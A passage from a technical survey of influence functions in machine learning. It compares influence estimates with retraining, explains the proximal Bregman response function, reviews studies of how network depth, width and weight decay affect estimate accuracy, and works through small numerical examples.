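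An influence estimate can match retraining from the already trained parameters (a warm start) but not retraining from the original starting point (a cold start). Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has two training points: A, with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and B, with inputs (1, 1) and target 3. Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches the only perfect fit, θ = (1, 2). Without A, any two parameters that add up to 3 fit B perfectly, so a warm start from (1, 2) stays where it is. A cold start from (0, 0) goes to the nearest perfect fit, (1.5, 1.5), which raises the loss on A (half the squared error) from 0 to 0.125. The self-influence of A is zero because a perfectly fitted example has no gradient, so the estimate matches only the warm start.

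### The pull that damping adds

Damping the Hessian by δ has the same effect on the score as adding the penalty (δ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the loss during retraining. This penalty keeps the parameters near θₛ, so a damped score estimates the effect of warm-start retraining with the penalty included. The proximity gap is the difference between the results of warm-start retraining with and without this penalty.

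On a quadratic loss, stopping retraining early has an effect similar to damping, as it does with LiSSA, so damping of 0.001 corresponds to roughly 10,000 retraining steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

### Parameters that have not converged

Retraining a model that had not finished training both removes the example and continues the training, and the extra training can hide the effect of the removal. In the first section's example of a line through the origin, the best slope for all three points was 0.571. Suppose training had stopped at 0.5. Retraining to convergence without (1, 1) raises the slope to 0.538, even though removing that point lowers the best slope by 0.033. The influence function, computed at 0.5, predicts a fall of 0.036. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in such cases, because the extra training obscures what the example did.

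In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence estimates on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25.5 million parameters, which they trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. For each of two randomly chosen test images, they took the 50 training images with the highest influence scores and retrained without each one in turn, starting from the trained parameters and running for two epochs (passes through the data). The correlation between predicted and actual changes was below 0.15 for both test images.

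They then trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The fall must have been on the picture of a kit fox, which started with a loss of 2.634, because the picture of a gila monster started with a loss of only 0.081. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to change a loss by nearly as much. The model's gradient was about as large as that of a standard pretrained ResNet-50 (20.18 against 15.89), so the model was not unusually far from a minimum.

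This experiment does not fully explain the low correlations. If the extra training had lowered the fox's loss by 0.679 in all 50 retrained models, the correlation would not have changed, because a shift shared by every run does not affect it. Only the part of the shift that varies between runs can lower the correlation. Basu and colleagues observed high variability among the retraining results, but a single extra run on the full data is not enough to determine how much of the shift was shared.

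Retraining from a warm start can also leave the minimum it began in. When Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) retrained a small fully connected network on MNIST in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, the test loss made sharp jumps. They suggest that the validation procedure may cause some of the apparent failures of influence functions.

### The proximal Bregman response function

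To separate removal from further training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with a loss for which θₛ is already the minimum. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for removing z is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The sum runs over all n training examples, and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction for example i has moved. If y is the network's output for that example at θ, yₛ is its output at θₛ, and Lᵢ is the loss as a function of the output, then

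Dᵢ(θ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ).

This quantity, a Bregman divergence, is how far the loss lies above its tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output has not changed and cannot be negative for the usual losses. With a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², where t is the label, it is ½(y − yₛ)². With cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In both cases the label cancels out, so the first term is lowest at the old predictions, whether they were right or wrong.

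The second term subtracts the loss on z, which favours parameters that fit z less well. The third term comes from damping and pulls the parameters towards their current values. Together, the terms describe how the network would change if it fit z somewhat less well while its training predictions and parameters stayed close to what they are now.

The damped Gauss-Newton influence function follows from this objective just as the original formula followed from the training loss. At θₛ, the gradient of each Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is zero, so the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the outputs vanishes. Before z loses any weight, the Hessian of the whole objective is therefore exactly G + δI, and the estimated change in the parameters is (1/n)(G + δI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ). The Gauss-Newton matrix is the correct matrix for this objective, not just a convenient substitute for the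 Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's internal activations, uses the PBRF for this reason.

The PBRF also remains well defined for networks that have many minima or have not finished training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimates the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation.

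### Linearisation and solver error

Two differences remain between the PBRF and a computed score. One is linearisation, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs, and uses only the gradient of the loss on z at θₛ. In the line example, with training stopped at 0.5 and no damping, the PBRF lowers the line's slope by 0.038, while the influence function predicts a drop of 0.036. This gap is the leverage correction from the first section, which is one source of linearisation error. Linearisation error grows when the removal changes the model more.

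Solver error arises when LiSSA or conjugate gradient stops before reaching the exact solution. Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradient, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that used different damping for the two methods.

### How large the five parts are

Bae and colleagues trained each network on the full dataset, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time. The cold start used the original run's initial parameters and, for the length of that run, its batch order, then continued for another half of the original number of epochs. Every other procedure started from θₛ and ran for half the original number of epochs. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. Values are comparable only within a row, because the models' outputs differ in number and scale.

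| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

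The sum of the five distances is an upper limit on the total mismatch, because movements in opposite directions can partly cancel. In every network, the three gaps together are much larger than the two errors. The transformer, which trained for only ten epochs, has the largest non-convergence gap and is the only model in the table whose linearisation and solver errors are not tiny. The MNIST averages are uncertain, because the warm-start gap of 0.208 has a reported spread of 0.732 across removals.

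The size of the warm-start gap conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that cold and warm starts end with similar parameters and match influence estimates about equally well. The conflict may come from the choice of networks. Bae and colleagues' MLPs had nearly 1.9 million weights, about 6,000 training images and no weight decay, so many minima were possible. Networks with similar parameters can also produce noticeably different outputs.

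The next table shows the Pearson correlations between influence estimates and each kind of reference result, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The MLP in the opening comparison shows the same contrast, with a correlation of 0.974 for the PBRF and −0.55 for cold-start retraining. The individual retraining figures are unreliable, however. The MLP's Spearman correlation for cold-start retraining is 0.01, so a few extreme cases probably produce the −0.55. The PBRF correlations also vary more across models when measured by rank, since LeNet's Spearman correlation is only 0.52.

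The Gauss-Newton matrix does not cause the mismatch. When Bae and colleagues replaced it with the actual Hessian for MLPs on four datasets, the estimates still had Pearson correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 with the PBRF and close to zero with cold-start retraining.

Retraining agrees more closely with influence estimates when it includes a control run. For the same four datasets, Bae and colleagues continued training once on all the data and once without the example, then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to θₛ. This cancels much of the effect of longer training. Compared with an ordinary warm start, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST, and from 0.24 to 0.52 and 0.44 to 0.92 on two regression datasets. Some of the poor results in the literature may therefore be due to the lack of a control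 run.

### What changes the five parts

Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time for an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, again on a tenth of MNIST.

| Setting increased | Range tested | Change in the five parts |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16 to 8,192 units per layer | Linearisation error falls |
| Depth | 1 to 15 layers | No strong relationship |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.5 | All five parts fall |
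| Training time | 100 to 9,000 epochs | Non-convergence gap falls |
| Damping | 0.000001 to 0.5 | Linearisation and solver errors fall, proximity gap grows |
| Share of data removed | 10% to 90% | Linearisation error rises sharply, warm-start gap grows |

Some of these changes matter more than others for predicting retraining. In the MNIST row of the earlier table, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps make up 98% of the sum. Widening that network can hardly improve the match with retraining, because it reduces an error that was already below 0.001. Training for longer reduces a part that makes up about half of the sum.

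Weight decay is the only setting that shrinks the warm-start gap when increased. Bae and colleagues attribute this to the loss behaving more like a single bowl. Increasing weight decay also changes the trained model, so a smaller gap does not show that the same examples matter as before. Bae and colleagues also searched for a suitable learning rate for each model, so the learning rate may differ in some comparisons too.

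### How long a prediction holds

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines how many training steps can follow a change to the data before the influence function's prediction fails. The paper proves that the influence formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible and the gradient is zero at the trained parameters, slightly changing an example's weight creates a new zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. However, retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

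The difficulty is that each training step starts from wherever the previous step ended, so a small difference between two runs can grow. Let ε be the change in weight and S the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Schioppa and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the distance between the two runs' parameters is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where C reflects how strongly the new weight changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. For a fixed number of steps this limit is proportional to ε, as a linear estimate requires. But the factor multiplying ε grows exponentially with training, so eventually even a small change in weight can move the parameters too far for a linear estimate.

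Schioppa and colleagues also measured the distance, because an upper limit does not show what usually happens. They continued training from a saved checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples, and kept the batch order and other randomness fixed. The distance grew exponentially for BERT on a text classification task and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. After a faster initial phase, the fitted rates for BERT were between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At BERT's training learning rate of 0.00001, the distance would double about every 500 to 2,300 steps.

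In a second experiment, they reduced the weight of one training example at a time and tracked the effect on test losses. Each of nine repetitions used 32 training examples and 16 test examples. After a few steps, influence scores for BERT predicted the changes well, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was never high. The correlation for TracIn, the method based on plain gradient products, peaked at 0.3 and then fell more slowly than for BERT.

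The early success also depended on the solver. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradient, the correlations stayed around zero throughout because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. They obtained usable scores by switching to the conjugate residual method, which tolerates negative eigenvalues.

A prediction would probably hold for longer after an ordinary removal than it did in these experiments. At every step, Schioppa and colleagues subtracted one hundredth of the example's loss from the batch loss. If the batch loss is an average, as it usually is, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images normally contributes an average of 1/50,000 of its loss per step, so the change was about 500 times as strong as removing the image. A weaker change would keep the two runs close for longer, although the difference between them would still grow exponentially and eventually become large.

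### When the PBRF is enough

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, but accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. Their experiments support this accuracy for small networks. However, part of the agreement arises because the PBRF includes the same damping as the score. With very heavy damping, the PBRF hardly moves, and the two agree closely whether or not the ranking is useful. A high correlation with the PBRF therefore shows that the calculation is accurate, but not which damping value to use. Klochkov and Liu's similar fine-tuning test also showed that agreement is not certain in other networks.

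The PBRF is enough for finding mislabelled examples. Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of the training images, and ranked the images by self-influence. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the wrong labels, whereas checking a random 20% of the images would find about 20% of them. Influence functions gave similar results. The task does not require an accurate forecast of retraining, because a person inspects each image and the ranking only has to put suspicious ones first. The experiment did not compare the ranking with a simpler one based on training loss, so it does not show that influence was necessary.

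Influence estimates also suit short-term corrections. Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabeled them with the test example's correct class, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than the same procedure with random examples of the wrongly predicted class. For ResNet, whose influence scores predicted loss changes less well, the average gain in success rate was only 2%.

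The PBRF is not enough to predict a new training run. Someone deciding which data to leave out of the next model needs to know the result of a cold start, and the correlations with cold starts ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The PBRF also cannot detect an effect like point A's in the earlier example, where the trained model fitted the point perfectly but a new model would not have. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning, the planting of harmful training examples, among the possible uses, but it also has to be tested by retraining, because an attack works only if a model trained on the altered data behaves as the attacker intended.

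The result of retraining also varies with the random seed, whereas Bae and colleagues held the initial parameters fixed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives a scaling rule which implies that halving the uncertainty in one example's measured effect takes about four times as many models.

Poor predictions for single removals do not rule out useful predictions for groups, as ASTRA's LDS for ResNet-9 shows.

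## Depth, width and type of network

An influence score combines a training gradient, a target gradient and a curvature matrix. All three depend on how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether influence estimates become less accurate as networks grow deeper and wider, and much of the disagreement comes from how they tested the estimates.

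### How the architecture enters the formula

In a fully connected layer, two examples have a large gradient product only if both their inputs to the layer and their gradients at its output are similar. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient adds up contributions from all positions. Two images can then have similar gradients even if the shape they share appears in different places. In most transformer layers, the gradient likewise adds up contributions from every token of a text.

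The architecture also affects how many directions in parameter space the data leave undetermined. In a classifier with K classes, each training example adds at most K − 1 directions of positive curvature to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so n examples add at most n(K − 1), or about 50,000 for a tenth of MNIST. Koh and Liang's small convolutional network has only 2,616 parameters, so the data can determine every direction. The MLP that Bae and colleagues used has nearly 1.9 million weights, so at least 97% of its directions have no curvature.

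These completely flat directions do not distort a Gauss-Newton score, because no training gradient has a component along them. They matter for retraining because they give the network its many equally good minima. Directions with slight curvature do affect Gauss-Newton scores.

Adding a layer can also change the curvature without changing any example's influence. For example, the line y = θx fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1) becomes a two-layer network with no activation function if its slope is written as a product θ₁θ₂. The best line and the effect of removing each point stay the same, but the Hessian now has two eigenvalues. One is zero, because raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ to compensate leaves the line unchanged. The other is (14/3)(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is 5.3 if the two factors are equal and 152 if they are 0.1 and 5.71. With a little damping, the influence scores in both cases are almost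 identical to those of the one-parameter line.

### Basu and colleagues' comparison of networks

In 2020, there were few tests of influence functions on deep networks beyond Koh and Liang's small one. Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. They used networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly, which ruled out solver error. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, chose the test flower with the highest loss, and selected the 16.6% of training flowers with the most influence on it. They then removed these flowers one at a time and continued training for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters.

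Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual loss changes from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell with depth and was considerably lower at eight layers. The influence function also became worse at ranking the sizes of the parameter changes, especially beyond five layers.

The next experiments used image networks of increasing depth. LeNet is an early convolutional network, with about 44,000 parameters in this version. VGG networks stack many more convolutional layers, and ResNets add connections that carry a layer's input past it. For each network, Basu and colleagues chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They found the 40 most influential training images for each test image, then removed them one at a time and retrained. As before, retraining started from the trained parameters, and it ran for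 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
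| VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 |

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. The first column supports this, as the Pearson correlation drops from 0.95 for the small convolutional network (CNN) to 0.24 for ResNet-50. The second column supports it much less, because for the median-loss image only the small CNN does clearly better than the others, and LeNet does no better than VGG13 or ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 does better than LeNet for the median-loss image and worse for the highest-loss one.

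With only 40 training images, the smaller differences are also unreliable. A measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.5, and a measured 0.49 with one between about 0.2 and 0.7. The gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on MNIST could therefore be chance, but the gap between ResNet-50 and the small CNN is too large for that.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because they were less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10. But the two datasets have similar numbers of training images, so a given network has about as many parameters per image on both. The explanation could hold only if over-parameterisation is measured relative to the difficulty of the task. Basu and colleagues also used the same weight decay for every architecture, and acknowledge that different networks may need different values.

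### Dependence on the test point

The choice of test image mattered about as much as the choice of network. For the small CNN on a tenth of MNIST, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, with the same network, training data and method. This weakens the comparison between architectures. Basu and colleagues selected the highest-loss image separately for each network, so the results for two networks in the table may differ partly because the test images differ.

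They also evaluated eight test images together, two from each of four levels of loss. The Pearson correlation was 0.91 for the small CNN and 0.15 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. An unlucky choice of a single test image cannot explain such a large difference, but the change of dataset could have contributed to it.

The shape of the loss may be one reason the accuracy of the estimates depends on the test point. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability p, and removing training data shifts its margin (the log-odds of the correct class) by a small amount m. The influence function predicts the linear part of the loss change and omits the quadratic part, which is about pm/2 times as large. For a shift of 0.2, the omitted part is about 10% of the linear part when p is 0.99 and 0.1% when p is 0.01. Estimates should therefore be more accurate for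 badly fitted test points, as they mostly were in Basu and colleagues' experiments. But removing a single image usually shifts the margin by much less than 0.2, so this can explain only part of the difference. Studies that use the LDS often measure the margin instead of the loss, which avoids the problem.

The small CNN's correlations fell substantially when Basu and colleagues replaced the 100 most influential training images with 100 from around the 30th percentile of influence scores. The scores in the second group were low and close together, so there was less real variation to predict. The good results for small networks therefore apply mainly to the most influential images.

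### A repetition with 50 runs

Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment with 50 training runs for each setting. They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five units per layer. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, showed no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the conflict with Basu and colleagues' earlier results to that paper's lack of statistical tests.

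The non-significant result is unlikely to be due to too few runs. If the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, the difference between two 50-run averages would have a standard error of 0.06. A fall of 0.26, which Basu and colleagues reported for width, would then be easy to detect.

However, the two experiments tested different estimates. Epifano and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer and retrained only that layer after removing a flower. They also removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues chose flowers by influence.

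The restriction to the last layer matters most. When the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex however many layers come before it. In the depth experiment, this layer always had 18 parameters (five weights and a bias for each of the three species). The experiment can show that last-layer scores predict last-layer retraining about equally well at different depths, but not whether depth makes scores for the whole network less accurate, because fixing the earlier layers removes the interactions between layers through which depth could do so.

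The results for larger image networks agree better. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 ten times each. The correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Both groups found low fidelity in larger networks but disagree about the cause.

Epifano and colleagues suspect that the measured loss changes partly reflect the retraining procedure, because of the jumps in test loss described earlier. If the retraining updated every layer, the network may have left its original minimum. If it updated only the last layer, the loss was convex, so the jumps would suggest that the steps were too large. Bae and colleagues' control runs support Epifano and colleagues' suspicion.

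Dataset size adds to the difficulty. Removing one flower from Iris changes the training loss by about 1 part in 150, while removing one image from MNIST changes it by about 1 part in 60,000. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from the variation between retraining runs. This helps explain why results on Iris look better than results on images, but not why results differ between networks trained on the same images.

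### Whether large eigenvalues cause the errors

Basu and colleagues proposed that depth harms influence estimates by increasing the curvature of the loss. As depth increased in their Iris networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose and the correlation fell. They also found that stronger weight decay reduced the curvature of a deep network and improved its estimates. These results fit the explanation, but depth and weight decay also change many other properties of a network.

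Epifano and colleagues dispute this link, arguing that if the largest eigenvalue increases with network size while fidelity stays the same, the eigenvalue cannot be what lowers fidelity. But their paper is inconsistent about whether the eigenvalue increases. According to the text, it rose significantly with width and depth, but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, there was no difference. If the caption is right, the experiment did not test whether the eigenvalue affects fidelity, because the eigenvalue did not vary.

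The two-layer line gives a clearer reason for doubt, because its largest eigenvalue could be 5.3 or 152 with no change in the scores or the true effects.

Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, derive an upper limit on the error that depends on the smallest curvature instead. They use a version of the influence function with the Hessian of the remaining data, which already includes the leverage correction. If the loss is strongly convex near the trained parameters, the error in predicting a quantity such as the test loss is at most

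B M ‖g‖² / (2σ³).

Here g is the removed example's gradient divided by n, and σ is the smallest curvature. B limits how fast the predicted quantity changes with the parameters, and M does the same for the Hessian. Halving σ makes the bound eight times as large, while the largest curvature does not appear in it.

The limit does not determine how accurate the estimates are in practice. It does not apply to the two-layer line, where the smallest curvature is zero, yet the scores there are as good as with one layer. Large eigenvalues could also occur with a rapidly changing Hessian, which means a higher M. They would then indicate less accurate estimates without causing the inaccuracy.

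Large eigenvalues force LiSSA to take smaller steps. When Basu and colleagues compared LiSSA-style estimates with exact inversion on Iris, the LiSSA-style estimates had slightly lower correlations, and the difference was greater in deeper networks. Solver error may therefore explain some of the decline in their larger image networks, for which they could not invert the Hessian exactly. It cannot explain the decline on Iris, which also appeared with exact inversion.

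### Measuring depth and width with many retrained models

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested depth and width with much more retraining. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and measured the LDS. For each setting, they trained 50 models on each of 100 random halves of the training data, or 5,000 models in total. With 50 runs per subset, even noise as strong as Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 would lower the correlation by only about 3%.

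They computed influence from the exact Hessian and from four increasingly rough approximations:

- the full Gauss-Newton matrix
- the Gauss-Newton matrix without the curvature between layers
- EK-FAC
- K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the correction to the eigenvalues.

For networks with 16 units per layer, the LDS fell for all five versions as the depth rose from one to four to eight hidden layers. Changing the width of a single-layer network from 32 to 64 to 128 units had a much smaller effect.

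This supports Basu and colleagues on depth but not on width. The number of parameters cannot explain the difference, because the deepest network has about 3,100 and the widest has about 9,600. However, even the widest network has fewer parameters than the roughly 14,500 directions that its training data could determine. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about width in networks with far more parameters than the data can determine. Bae and colleagues tested such widths and found that linearisation error fell.

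Hong and colleagues traced part of the depth effect to the approximations. Deeper networks had more curvature between layers, which EK-FAC ignores. The table shows how much each of the four approximation steps contributes to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

| Approximation step | One layer | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 12% | 40% | 19% |
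| Drop the curvature between layers | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | 34% | 12% | 30% |
| Use K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 46% | 24% | 24% |

Dropping the curvature between layers accounts for about a quarter of the loss in the deeper networks and less than a tenth in the shallowest. EK-FAC's eigenvectors also matched the true ones less closely as depth increased. Its eigenvalue correction cannot fix that mismatch, because it changes only the curvature assigned to each direction, not the directions.

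The LDS also fell with depth when the exact Hessian was used, so better approximations of the Hessian would not remove the whole effect. Incomplete training may explain some of the rest. All networks in the depth comparison trained for 100 epochs, and the eight-layer network had a higher LDS after 1,000. At 100 epochs, the Gauss-Newton matrix also matched the Hessian less closely in the eight-layer network than in the shallow one, which would be expected if the deeper network fitted its data less well.

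How Hong and colleagues inverted the matrices could also matter. They used no damping and discarded every direction with a curvature between −0.0001 and 0.0001. They did not test other cut-offs, so the comparison may depend partly on how many useful directions this cut-off removed at each depth.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Hong and colleagues tested only MLPs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests the same method, ASTRA, on more types of network: MLPs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets; ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10; and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Scores from a single trained model reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many of these settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to 0.6.

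These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that influence estimates generally fail in deep networks. ASTRA largely corrected EK-FAC's low LDS on ResNet-9, which on its own would have suggested a general failure in convolutional networks. In a preliminary test in 2020, Basu and colleagues also removed groups of images from the training data, using ResNet-18. The correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST, depending on group size, and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. The network, solver and retraining procedure all differ from those in the ASTRA experiments, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

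Influence estimates for a network could have an LDS of 0.5 and still do badly on a leave-one-out test like Basu and colleagues'. Each retrained model in the ASTRA experiments used a random half of the data, so the differences between models were far larger than the effect of removing one example.

Comparing LDS values between architectures requires a correction for noise. The GPT-2 experiment used ten fine-tuned models for each of 100 subsets. With ten runs per subset and the noise levels that Vary and colleagues estimated, a measured correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a true one of about 0.61 for GPT-2 but 0.70 for ResNet-9. The true correlation can therefore be higher for ResNet-9 even when the measured values are equal. With twenty runs per subset, the measured correlation for ResNet-9 would still be about 8% too low.

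Averaging scores over several trained models has a similar effect on comparisons. With c again standing for the ratio of noise to stable variance in the scores, Vary and colleagues' formula implies that going from one model to E models multiplies the correlation by

√((1 + c) / (1 + c/E)).

With a c of 0.5, averaging ten models would raise a correlation of 0.50 to 0.60. Averaging helps more for an architecture whose scores vary more between seeds, so the ranking of two architectures can change between using one model and averaging ten.

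Results for one transformer can also depend heavily on the method. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports tests on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, after one epoch of fine-tuning on Wikitext. A method based on gradient similarity had an LDS of 0.198 (standard deviation 0.109). The paper's own method, which samples parameters near the trained ones instead of inverting a Hessian, reached only 0.11 after a wide search over its settings. EK-FAC scored higher than 0.11. A low LDS for a transformer may therefore reflect the attribution method and its settings more than the architecture.

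## L2 regularisation and weight decay

An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the parameters to the training loss, so training favours small parameters. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. The two differ under optimisers such as Adam, so a variant called AdamW applies the decay separately. A penalty can change both which training examples matter and how well influence scores measure their effects.

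### The two effects of a penalty

The penalised training loss is

Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where α is the strength of the penalty and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty has curvature α in every direction, so it adds α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the influence formula this works just as damping does, by limiting the weight of flat directions.

The penalty also has a gradient, αθ, which moves the minimum. Training now ends where the examples' gradients add up to −αθ instead of zero. If the loss is quadratic, the penalty multiplies the minimum's distance from zero by μ/(μ + α) along a direction with curvature μ, so the parameters shrink most along flat directions. The influence formula evaluates every gradient at the new minimum, so those gradients change too.

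Damping has only the first effect, because its penalty is centred on the trained parameters instead of zero and so does not move them.

### The three points with a penalty

The earlier example fitted the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Adding 7θ² to half the sum of squared errors sets α to 14 and doubles the curvature from 14 to 28. The best slope halves, from 8/14 to 8/28, or about 0.286.

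| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Estimated change in θ | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.714 | 0.036 | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| (2, 2) | 1.429 | 0.143 | −0.102 | −0.119 |
| (3, 1) | 0.143 | 0.321 | −0.015 | −0.023 |

Without the penalty, (3, 1) was the most influential point, and removing it raised the slope by 0.429. With the penalty, it is the least influential, and removing it lowers the slope slightly. The original line passed well above this point, at a height of 1.71, so the point pulled the slope down. The penalised line passes just below it, at 0.86, so the point pulls the slope up slightly. With a penalty of 5θ², the line would go through the point, which would then have no influence.

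The exact changes come from refitting the line, so the new ranking is not an estimation error. Whether a measure of agreement detects it depends on how the measure orders the changes. The Spearman correlation between the fits with and without the penalty is −0.5 if the changes are ranked by size, but 1 if they are ranked from most negative to most positive, because that order stays the same.

By contrast, damping by the same amount leaves the slope at 0.571 and only doubles the curvature, which halves the estimates to −0.015, −0.061 and +0.077. The point (3, 1) still ranks first, as it should, because the model has not changed. But the estimates were already too small before damping, so halving them increases the error.

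The penalty also makes the estimates more accurate. Each point now contributes a smaller share of the total curvature, so the exact change for (3, 1) is 1.5 times the estimate instead of 2.8 times. However, the estimates can still rank the points in the wrong order. With a slightly stronger penalty of 8θ², the estimates are −0.024 for (1, 1) and −0.020 for (3, 1), while the exact changes are −0.025 and −0.029.

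These calculations include the penalty in the Hessian. Software that differentiates only the examples' losses would use a curvature of 14 instead of 28 and double every estimate in the table. Adding damping equal to the missing curvature would correct this.

### A fixed penalty or a share for each example

So far the penalty has stayed the same when a point was removed. Suppose instead that each example's loss includes a third of the penalty. Removing a point then also removes a third of the penalty, which lowers α from 14 to 9.33. The exact changes in slope become +0.028 for (1, 1), −0.079 for (2, 2) and +0.063 for (3, 1). The changes for (1, 1) and (3, 1) are now positive instead of negative, because weakening the penalty raises the slope by more than losing the point lowers it.

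This can happen unintentionally, because training code often minimises the average loss plus a penalty with a fixed coefficient. Removing an example gives each remaining example a slightly larger share of the average, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to their total loss. For the three points, this gives exactly the same results as the shared penalty.

Giving each example a share of the penalty adds the same amount to every example's gradient, and so the same amount to every influence score for a given target. In the three-point example, it adds 0.048 to each estimated change in slope, giving +0.022, −0.054 and +0.032. These now sum to zero, as they did without any penalty.

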